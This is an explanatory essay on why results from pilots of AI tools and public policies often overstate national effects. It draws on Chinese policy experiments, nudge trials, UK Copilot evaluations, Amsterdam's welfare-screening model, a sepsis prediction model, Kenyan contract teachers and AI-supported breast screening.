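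Ambition explains part of the gap. Local politicians who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, and a prefecture (the level of government between province and county) joined more experiments in years when its leader had better prospects of promotion. Favouritism also played a part, as a ministry assigned 28.8% more experiments to a province after someone who had worked there became its minister. Provinces don't choose ministers, so this increase is unlikely to reflect a sudden improvement in the province. The central government also avoided places with recent unrest. Wang and Yang estimate that political motives together account for nearly half of the tilt towards richer places.

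### Are capable places chosen for good reason?

Organisers can have good reasons to pick a strong site. A badly run office may botch a good tool, and the minister would then learn about the office rather than the tool. Failure at a strong site is also informative, because a system that the best hospital in the country cannot make work will probably not work in the worst. If the system could hurt people, competent staff are more likely to notice the danger in time.

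These are fair reasons to begin with a capable site, but they explain little of what happened in China. If ministries had chosen rich places for their administrative skill, the tilt towards them should have been greatest for complicated policies that needed several ministries to cooperate, but it was slightly greater for simple ones. It was also greater for policies whose future was uncertain than for those the government already planned to adopt, even though a representative trial matters most for uncertain policies. Wang and Yang then calculated which sites a government should choose if it cared only about the results it expected and had no need to persuade sceptics. Fewer than 5% of these designs leaned noticeably towards richer places, and none leaned as far as the typical real experiment.

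Political motives explain about half of the tilt, so capacity may explain some of the rest, and the defence may be partly right. Not every country has the same problem. Wang and Yang cite other researchers who found little tilt among the American states that lead in policy innovation, and little in trials of cash transfers and small loans started by two research organisations. Chinese officials compete for promotion through their pilots, which is a reason to expect more bias there than in a system where pilots do not help anyone's career.

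But even when the site was chosen sensibly, the minister's result still comes from a strong site. From 2003, for example, the Chinese government let some provinces deal directly with their counties, bypassing the prefectures, in the hope of speeding up the counties' economic growth. The first counties were much richer than the rest, and the reform helped them, so judging by them alone would have made it look like a success. Later rounds brought in poorer counties, which did worse than before. Wang and Yang project that the reform would have had no net effect across the whole country, with gains in some counties and losses in others. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without adopting the reform.

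The organisers' reasons justify a first round in capable places, but a second round in ordinary ones is needed before anyone uses the size of the benefit in a national plan. In some jobs, a trial in a capable place could instead understate the benefit of AI, since chatbots helped less expert workers most in several trials. The minister still needs to know how the organisers chose the site to guess the direction of the bias.

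A biased trial can still be better than no local variation at all, so the Chinese evidence is not an argument against piloting. After 2013 China moved towards tighter central control of policy. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports that local governments then did less to adapt policies to their own conditions, often at a real economic cost. The underlying paper of the same title (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) estimates that the costs of centralising significantly outweighed the benefits.

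### Extra effort that stops when the trial does

If a county joins a farm insurance experiment and its agricultural spending rises, the experiment may not be the cause. The county might have had more money for everything that year, agricultural spending might have risen across the country, or the county might always have favoured farming. Wang and Yang therefore used a triple-difference method, which compares the county's agricultural spending with its other spending, with agricultural spending in other counties, and with its own past. The increase that remained was about 5% for each additional experiment, and it was larger where local leaders had stronger hopes of promotion.

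When the government extended the policies to the whole country, counties outside the trials showed no such increase. The trials had therefore tested the policies together with some extra money, which the rest of the country did not get.

A careful government could allow for this by asking how much each site had spent. To find out whether Beijing did so, Wang and Yang looked for events that would improve a site's results but were unrelated to the policy's quality. One was a windfall from land. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and they earn more when national interest rates stimulate demand and when their terrain is flat enough to build on. Yet when a county's land revenue doubled in a year during an experiment, the policy being tested was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national.

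Another test used changes of local party secretary during an experiment. Some new secretaries had better prospects of promotion than their predecessors, and so more reason to make the experiment succeed. An increase of one standard deviation in those prospects raised the chance of national adoption by 7.1 percentage points. Changes of secretary before the experiment had no such effect.

Wang and Yang conclude that the government mistook some of the effects of money and effort for the effects of the policy itself. The land test supports this better than the leadership test does, because an ambitious official might also lobby for the policy in Beijing, which would raise its chances of adoption without misleading anyone about its results. Still, both tests point the same way, and the consequences were large. The policies' effects on local economic growth were 74% smaller after the national roll-out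 than in the trials, though this figure comes from Chinese reforms and cannot simply be applied to a chatbot.

AI pilots also attract extra effort, some of it legitimate. Training and encouragement may be part of what makes the tool useful, in which case the national rollout should pay for them too. The minister should worry when the pilot had a support team but the national budget covers only the licences.

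### Results that nobody publishes

Ministers mostly read about the pilots that somebody chose to write up. The best measure of how much this matters comes from trials of "nudges", small changes to how officials present a choice or a message, such as simpler wording in a reminder letter. Academics had published many of these trials, and governments then set up teams to run their own.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published trials of nudges with every comparable trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. In the published trials, a nudge raised the share of people who took the intended action, such as getting vaccinated, by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the 126 government trials, which covered 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points.

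Small samples and selective publication could have inflated the published results, so this gap doesn't show that any benefit shrinks to a sixth of its size when a government takes it over. *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos's earlier working paper, reports that the typical group that received a nudge had 484 people in the published studies and 10,006 in the government trials. Small groups produce noisy estimates. With groups of 484, researchers had a good chance of detecting only effects of 6.3 points or more, and an estimate had to reach roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points could reach that threshold only if chance roughly tripled its estimated effect. If journals and researchers then drop the studies that fall short, the published record will consist largely of studies in which chance inflated the estimate.

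The published studies fit that account, since results just above the usual threshold for significance were more than four times as common as results just below it. The government trials showed no such jump, because the two teams kept records of everything they ran, including the 87% of trials never written up as a paper. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a study without a significant result was only about a tenth as likely to be written up and published as one with a significant result. Correcting for this reduced the average effect in the journals from almost nine points to 3.2, with a wide margin of error.

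In the final version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often spoke to people in person or redesigned the choice they faced, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. Because the government trials were not larger versions of the academic ones, the comparison does not measure how much a given nudge's effect shrinks at larger scale.

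So a minister should not divide every pilot result by six. A pilot with thousands of participants, whose organisers promised beforehand to publish whatever they found, avoids the main cause of the gap. A pilot with 50 participants that came to light because it went well deserves more than a sixfold discount, since its true effect could be zero.

Governments shelve disappointing pilots too. Wang and Yang note that in China a failed experiment usually stops expanding, and the government seldom cancels one openly. Barcelona's rule on publishing impact studies leaves a similar gap. The minister can fill such gaps by asking an agency to list every AI pilot it has started and what became of each. It also helps to ask people who have run many trials. When DellaVigna and Linos invited forecasts of the government results, the typical guess was 4 points, but people who ran nudges professionally guessed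 1.95.

### Minutes saved, according to the people who saved them

From the end of September to the end of December 2024, twelve British public bodies gave 20,000 staff licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The main finding reported in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) was that users saved 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

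Those minutes are estimates that users gave in a survey near the end of the trial, not measured times. The survey asked users to pick a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the answers. To answer, users had to remember three months of work and estimate how much longer each task would have taken without Copilot. The trial had no comparison group.

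The people who replied may also have been unrepresentative. About 7,100 of 20,000 replied, and only 2% of them had never used the tool, yet around 20% of licence holders were inactive in any given month. The definitions differ a little, but non-users were probably less likely to reply. If we make the extreme assumption that everyone who didn't reply saved nothing, the average saving falls to about nine minutes. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that the savings were self-reported and that it could not find out how people spent the time they saved. It also reports that individual departments had to put substantial effort into getting staff to use the tool.

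One of the twelve bodies, the Department for Business and Trade, looked more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept a diary for a week, recording each task they did with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If someone hadn't used the output, or wouldn't have done the task without Copilot, the evaluators counted the time spent on it as lost. They also watched a few staff do set tasks with and without Copilot.

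| Task | Average saving in the diaries, before adjustment | After adjustment | Copilot users in the observed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 29 minutes faster, with more accurate and better work |
| Data analysis | 2 hours | 0.6 hours | Over 4 minutes slower, with less accurate and worse work |
| Presentations | 0.8 hours | None | Nearly 8 minutes faster, with less accurate and worse work |
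| Writing an email | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours | 13 seconds faster, with slightly more accurate and better work |

Data analysis is the most worrying case, because staff believed the tool was saving them hours while the observed users were slower and made more mistakes. But only eleven people took part in the observed sessions, so differences in skill could explain a good deal, and the department treats the results as supplementary. The adjustment is also harsh because it counts a summary that nobody would have written without Copilot purely as lost time, when the summary may still be worth having. Even so, it addresses a real problem that the 26-minute figure does not account for. The same problem would matter in Auckland, where a resident who would never have phoned the council has not saved eight minutes by using the assistant.

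Another check is Microsoft's usage data, which show that staff at the Department for Business and Trade used Copilot an average of 72 times each over 63 working days. If staff in other departments used it a similar amount, each use would have to save about 23 minutes to add up to 26 minutes a day. A good summary of a long meeting might save that much time, but tidying an email would not.

The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to staff it picked at random. This good design let the evaluators compare enthusiasts with everyone else, and they found no difference in satisfaction. But the comparison was weak, because only about 54 diaries came from the randomly chosen staff, and volunteers seem to have been about twice as likely to return one. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without a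 licence had noticed no improvement. Productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, so these findings leave open whether the tool raised it.

The newest British evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), adds a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without a licence, adjusted for differences in grade, job and keenness on AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The comparison group makes this estimate more credible than the earlier trial's 26 minutes, but the two trials differed in too many other ways for the seven-minute gap to measure the effect of adding one.

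The researchers acknowledge three problems that the adjustment could not fix. Staff got licences by volunteering or being nominated by a colleague, nobody measured their work before the trial, and all outcomes were self-reported. The department also gave licences only to central office staff, not to frontline staff in its Jobcentres, where the public goes for help with work and benefits. A national plan that multiplied 19 minutes by the whole workforce would apply an estimate from office workers to people whose job is to talk to claimants.

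### What the trials promise and what Denmark recorded

Even an accurate saving in a trial may not show up across an economy. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots ought to be useful, including software development, accounting and teaching. Users reported saving 2.8% of their working hours on average, whereas controlled trials in the same occupations had often found productivity gains above 15%.

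Humlum and Vestergaard give two reasons for the gap. Researchers had concentrated their trials on the occupations with the most to gain, which is site selection by job instead of by county. Many ordinary workers also lacked the favourable conditions that trial participants had, such as encouragement from an employer. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, 83% had used one for work, compared with 47% of those without encouragement. Encouraged users also reported benefits 10% to 40% greater. Some of these differences may arise because firms that encourage chatbots differ in other ways, but they suggest that a pilot's support team can account for part of its result.

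The effect on pay was smaller still. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who adopted chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The updated version of their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), uses records to December 2024. It finds no effect on earnings or recorded hours and rules out an average change of more than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for workers who reported large gains.

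This does not prove that the workers were wrong about the minutes they saved, because pay and hours do not measure output. A teacher who marks faster may give better lessons for the same salary. In the earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains showed up in their pay. About 85% of users said they put the saved time into other tasks, and in supportive workplaces about one user in six had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced. The summary for policymakers, RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, sensibly concludes that surveys alone may overstate AI's reach.

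For the minister, the weak point is converting saved minutes into money. An agency can multiply 26 minutes by its headcount and average salary and report a large sum, but it saves that money only if it employs fewer people, pays for fewer hours or gets something done that it would otherwise have bought. There is no sign that this had happened in Denmark by the end of 2024. If the aim is a better service, the agency should measure queues or mistakes directly.

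National results go out of date just as pilot results do. The Danish figures stop in 2024, and AI systems have become much more capable since. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would also miss any change that affected both equally. More recent American data are more worrying. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) calculates that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes, but it was no worse in workplaces that had encouraged chatbots, so AI adoption by those employers did not seem to be the cause. It is unclear whether that still holds in 2026.

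### Signs of inflation in a pilot report

A reader can find most of these problems in the methods section or an annex, or by noticing that the report has neither.

- The participants volunteered, or their managers nominated them, and nobody compared them with staff who did not apply.
- The organisers do not explain how they chose the site. Ask which places they turned down, and how the chosen one differs from the average in income, staffing and quality of records.
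- The pilot left out the hardest part of the service, such as frontline staff or complicated cases.
- Participants had training, a help desk or senior attention that the national budget does not include.
- Less than half of the participants answered the survey. Usage logs can show whether the silent ones were also the ones who had stopped using the tool.
- The savings are people's own estimates, with no timed tasks and no records from before the trial.
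- The total includes outputs that nobody used, or tasks that nobody would have done without the tool.
- The sample is small and the effect is surprisingly large. In a small trial, a modest effect can reach statistical significance only with the help of luck.
- The organisers measured many outcomes and feature a few. A plan that they published before the trial would show which ones they had meant to rely on.
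- The people reporting the result stand to gain a promotion, a contract or more funding from a success.
- Minutes become pounds or dollars without any evidence that spending, hours or backlogs changed.

Some features of a pilot lower the measured result instead. In the cross-government Copilot trial, some staff got their licences a month late and the Christmas holidays disrupted the final month, so people had less time to learn the tool than they would in permanent use. A report that lists such handicaps but none of the advantages above is worth rereading to see whether it left any out.

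## Adjust for different people and different operators

Even if the minister's pilot passes those checks, its result may be wrong for the country, which has a different mix of people and may need a different organisation to run the service. Statisticians have a good method of adjusting for the mix of people, provided its assumptions hold. Adjusting for a change of operator is harder, because no census records how well an agency runs a service.

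### Reweighting a local result

In an invented example, an assistant resolves 80% of requests from younger users and 50% from older ones. In the pilot city, 90% of users are younger, so the overall figure is 77% (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50). Nationally, only 60% would be younger. If each age group does as well as it did in the city, the national figure will be 68% (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50), lower only because a larger share of users are older.

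Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this kind of calculation is legitimate. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. To transport a result is to carry a measured effect from one place to another by an explicit calculation with stated assumptions. Their transport formula for this case is:

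`P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)`

Here x is the treatment (using the assistant), y is the outcome (a resolved request) and z is the group (younger or older). P is a probability in the trial city, and P* is a probability in the target population. The "do" means that researchers assigned the treatment instead of observing who chose it. Σz means "add up over all the groups". So the minister multiplies each group's success rate in the trial by that group's share of the target population, then adds the results.

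The formula is attractive because it requires an experiment in only one place and, from the target, only a count of people in each group. But the count must cover the people who would use the service, and a national census could give too much weight to groups who will never use it.

A minister also needs to know how the assistant compares with what people have now. Suppose the existing phone line resolves 70% of younger people's requests and 60% of older people's.

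| | Younger users | Older users | Pilot mix (90/10) | National mix (60/40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 80% | 50% | 77% | 68% |
| Phone line | 70% | 60% | 69% | 66% |
| Gain from the assistant | +10 points | −10 points | +8 points | +2 points |

The success rate falls by nine points between the city and the country. More importantly, the gain falls from eight points to two, because the assistant leaves older people worse off and they make up a larger share of the country's population. If the minister gave the assistant to younger people and kept the phone line for older ones, the national success rate would be 72%, better than with either service alone. The pilot's average would not have shown this option.

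### When the formula fails

The calculation assumes that the assistant's success rate for each age group is the same nationally as it was in the city. Suppose instead that official web pages outside the city are out of date, and that older people there ask more about pensions and care, which are complicated. If the assistant resolves 70% of younger people's requests and 35% of older people's, the national figure is 56%, not 68%. A more accurate count of older people would not correct this, because the error is in the success rates.

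The formula can also fail because the pilot recorded the wrong thing. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a Los Angeles trial in which age determines how people respond to treatment, but the researchers recorded only how well people spoke the language. Language scores differ in New York. The Los Angeles average applies there without adjustment if the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn the language earlier, but not if New Yorkers are older. Researchers cannot tell from the language scores which explanation is right.

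Public agencies often have this problem because they have only the data in their records. Suppose the pilot grouped people by whether they had an online account, and 96% of account holders in the city were younger. The assistant would resolve 79% of account holders' requests. If a national campaign has since signed up many pensioners, so that only 70% of account holders are younger, that figure would be 71%, because "account holder" describes a different mix of people nationally than it did in the city.

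Groups defined by something the treatment changes are also unsuitable. Someone might sort users by how confident they felt with the assistant after a month, but using it made some of them confident. The minister would need to know how confident people in the target would become after using it, which a headcount taken beforehand cannot measure. It is safer to group people by characteristics that were settled before the pilot began.

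### Drawing where two places differ

Pearl and Bareinboim make these assumptions visible with a selection diagram. Researchers start with an ordinary causal diagram, drawing each factor as a point and an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the assistant, arrows would run from both age and use of the assistant to the outcome, and from age to use, since younger people are keener to try it. The researchers then add a square, marked S, with an arrow to every factor that may come about differently in the two places.

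| Where the square points | What differs between city and country | What the minister can do |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The country has more older people | Reweight the results for each age group |
| Use of the assistant | Some regions advertise it more | Use the pilot's effect unchanged, if the pilot gave people the assistant at random |
| The outcome | Web pages are worse, or questions are harder | Record what causes the difference and reweight by that too, or measure results in the target |
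| Every factor | Nothing is known to be the same | Start again with evidence from the target |

Leaving a square off a factor means assuming that the factor works the same way in both places, which is easy to overlook. The minister's 68% forecast depends on leaving out the square that points to the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A pilot report does this when it lists ten reasons for caution and then applies its result to the whole country.

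Drawing the diagram does not prove that its squares are in the right places. An earlier paper, *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011), shows two diagrams that fit the same data, but a result can be transported under only one of them. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how the service works. The minister can ask the staff who answer the phones whether older people in other regions ask different questions, and then check with a small sample. If 200 older users in a second region tried the assistant, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, small enough to tell 35% from 50%.

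### Amsterdam: a correction that did not hold

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. The city built a model called Smart Check to do this first screening. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not nationality, sex or age. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of real problems and treat groups more fairly than caseworkers did.

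The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

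The team corrected this by giving more weight in training to past cases in which a Western applicant had a real problem or a non-Western applicant had none, and less weight to the opposite cases. On the old applications, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city claimed that the model chose cases better than staff did and treated people more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

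In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. The original model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by journalists who had access to the model, adds that the model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding real problems.

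The city, by contrast, reports on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance remains open because Lighthouse Reports relied on totals that the city calculated for it, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

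The pilot may have been too small to settle whether the model was biased. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. With 800 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap that size. These proportions are invented, but they show how journalists could report a reversal while the city called the same evidence inconclusive. A pilot large enough to measure average accuracy can be much too small to compare groups.

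It is easier to explain why the model flagged too many people. The past cases used for training came from people somebody had already suspected, and more than half had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks that raising the score needed for a flag would have solved this problem, but it has no similar explanation for the change in who was wrongly flagged. The correction had balanced errors among people in the old files, but nothing guaranteed that the same characteristics would predict the same things about new applicants, so a selection diagram needed a square on that link.

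The correction also addressed only nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the gap widened after the reweighting. Lighthouse Reports notes that some such conflict is unavoidable, because improving one measure of fairness can worsen another when groups differ in how often they actually need investigation. A minister told that a model is "unbiased" should ask on which measure, for which groups and in which year's data.

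A city official stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, and the council later agreed. Applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It would have been safer to first run the corrected model silently on new applications while caseworkers kept making the decisions. The city would probably have seen the problem before any investigator acted on a flag, and it could have compared the model with the caseworkers on the same people.

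Amsterdam consulted the people affected. Its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, made the city drop some characteristics from the model, including age. In March 2022 the council advised the city to abandon the project, arguing that the system intruded on everyone's rights to find a small number of irregular applications. The city went ahead, so Smart Check would have been weak evidence of consent even if the model had worked perfectly.

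### A sepsis model that varied between hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

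Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an area under the curve of 0.63. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model did well in some hospitals and worse than guessing in others.

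Adjusting for patients' ages would probably not have fixed this. One of the model's inputs was whether a patient had received antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection. Part of the model's performance therefore came from doctors' own judgment, and doctors' prescribing habits differ between hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and each hospital system can now train the model further on its own past patients, but people still cite the 2021 result as if it described the current product. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on about 227,000 hospital visits in four American health systems, and the new version beat the old one at all four. The researchers set the alert score at each system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

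| Health system | Area under the curve | Score needed for an alert | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

These results are far better, but no single setting would suit all four. Michigan would miss many of the patients it now catches at an alert score of 14 if it copied Emory's 37, while Emory's nurses would face many more false alarms at Michigan's score. The model did worst at the two specialist university hospitals, where patients are sicker and sepsis more often develops after admission. It also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis before that result was available, so the researchers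 had to leave them out.

The improvement came with local training, but Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis it learned from, so the study cannot show how much local training contributed. All four systems had trained the model locally, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge how it would perform otherwise. A national health service that bought the same product should therefore pay for every hospital group to train and check its own copy. The study also shows how slowly an improvement can spread. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 still used the old one.

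### The same teachers under two employers

A pilot's operator can matter as much as its users. The clearest test compared two operators directly in Kenyan schools. Charities had run earlier trials, which found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts that they could renew if the teacher did well. In 2009 the Kenyan government decided to try the idea itself.

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, randomly divided 192 government primary schools from all eight provinces into three groups of 64. The Ministry of Education ran the extra-teacher programme in one group, the charity World Vision ran it in another, and the third got no extra teacher. The contracts, grades taught and timing were the same under both operators.

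Pupils in the charity's schools gained about 0.18 standard deviations in English and maths, roughly enough to move an average pupil past 7 in every 100 peers. The gain in the ministry's schools was close to zero.

That contrast is less certain than summaries of the study usually suggest. Without an adjustment for earlier test scores, the gains were similar, at 0.15 under the charity and 0.12 under the ministry. The ministry's schools happened to start with better scores, so an equal final score meant less progress. Adjusting for this is reasonable, and Bold and colleagues checked that the random allocation and the tests were sound. But the adjusted gap of 0.16 was only weakly significant. A second method, which compared each school with its own past, gave a gap of 0.20 with stronger evidence.

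According to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, teachers in the ministry's schools waited an average of three months for late pay, compared with two in the charity's schools, and were in class 63% of the time, compared with 73%. Fewer of the ministry's schools had a monitoring visit. Of the administrative problems, only the pay delays were associated with significantly lower test scores.

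A national dispute over teachers' jobs also affected the trial. A few months in, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them, which the government granted in 2011. The teachers in the trial were not formally covered by that deal, but those employed by the ministry were more likely to identify with the union and less likely to believe that their contracts depended on performance. If they expected a permanent job whatever happened, the contract gave them little reason to work harder. A charity hiring one teacher in each of 64 schools would not have provoked a national dispute.

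The trial also varied the contracts. The largest gains came where teachers earned a higher salary and the school's parent committee was trained to supervise them, and this held under both employers. But some of these combinations covered only four schools, so the exact figures are unreliable. When the government expanded the programme, it did not adopt the versions that had worked best.

Bold and colleagues leave open that governments can run what charities have tested, and they cite large deworming campaigns as successes. *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sierra Leone* notes that other education studies have also found smaller effects when governments run the programs. How much a change of operator matters probably depends on the task. A deworming pill works the same way whoever hands it out, but a contract that rewards good teaching works only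 if somebody checks the teaching and pays on time.

The same question applies to AI pilots, because a specialist digital team or the supplier's engineers often run the pilot and an ordinary agency then has to run the service. If the assistant depends on someone correcting wrong answers every week, it is more like the teaching contract than the pill. The minister can test this by copying the Kenyan design and randomly assigning half of the offices in the next stage to the specialist team and half to the agencies that will run the service permanently. If the results differ, the agencies' figure is the one to use in the national plan. The comparison would still miss any opposition that only a national programme provokes, unless the national expansion happens at the same time, as it did in Kenya.

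### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Some AI results hold in more than one place. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to one supported by AI, in which software rated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images, and two read the highest-risk ones.

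Gommers and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026) that the AI-supported procedure found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though chance could explain that difference. These cancers are an important check because, if the software had mainly found extra tumours that would never have caused harm while missing dangerous ones, more dangerous ones should have appeared later. Interim results also showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work, ecancer reported.

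In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed about 463,000 women aged 50 to 69 who had routine screening at 12 sites in Germany. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and they called back a slightly smaller share of women for more tests. Unlike in the Swedish trial, the women were not randomly assigned. Radiologists chose whether to use the software, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the examinations in the two groups, and something they did not measure could explain part of the gain.

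The German sites used a different company's software from the Swedish study, and they used it in a different way. Two radiologists still read each image, and the software warned them when they judged an image normal that it had flagged as suspicious. The two studies also overlapped in time. Together they support a broader finding, that AI can help radiologists in an organised screening programme find more cancers without more false alarms. This is more useful to a minister than two tests of one product, because it suggests that the benefit does not depend on one company's software or one way of using it.

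A selection diagram for these two countries would have few squares. Both invite women to regular screening by age rather than symptoms, so the women are broadly similar. Both use digital X-rays taken in standard positions, and both normally have two radiologists read each image. A biopsy confirms whether the software was right, whereas in Amsterdam an official had to judge whether an application had deserved investigation. Radiologists kept the final decision, though it is a separate question whether they stay as careful when they read far more images with AI. In both the studies and ordinary practice, the operators were established screening centres using their usual staff.

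Some countries lack these conditions. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI has no second reading to save, and the comparison with two radiologists does not match the care most American women get. The Swedish trial also used one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists. A country with double reading and similar equipment could reasonably begin by introducing AI at several ordinary screening centres and checking the results against the Swedish and German figures. Where one overworked radiologist reads every image and the images come from old machines, the health service would need its own trial.

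## Look for failures too rare for a pilot to show

Reweighting can correct a pilot's result only for failures that the pilot recorded. If an assistant told users to stop taking a vital medicine in one of every 100,000 conversations, a trial of a few thousand would probably miss it. Running more conversations would be enough to reveal a rare failure like this, but not failures that arise because users or systems affect one another.

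### What a clean pilot rules out

Suppose the minister's pilot covers 3,000 conversations and nobody finds a dangerous answer. Let p be the chance that any one conversation goes dangerously wrong. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still fits the result reasonably well is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

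`(1 − p)^n = 0.05`

`n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3`

`p ≈ 3/n`

The last step works because the natural logarithm ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

For 3,000 conversations, the limit is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a national service handling 10 million conversations would give 10,000 dangerous answers. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the pilot cannot show that.

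A failure that happens once in a million conversations has a 0.3% chance of appearing in this pilot. Nationally, it would happen about ten times on average, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of not happening at all.

To be confident that the expected number of failures nationwide is below one, the minister would need to bring the limit on the failure rate down to 1 in 10 million. That takes 30 million trials without a failure, three times the number of conversations the service will handle. Even then, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10 million would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in national use.

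A single failure in 3,000 conversations raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, so it makes little sense to treat no failures as a pass and one as a disaster. One failure mainly shows that the problem is possible, which no number of clean conversations could have ruled out.

### Was the pilot really clean?

Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a drug may still cause an unobserved side effect, but the rule can make that effect look more common than it is. The rule gives an upper limit, so the minister should not report that limit as the expected rate.

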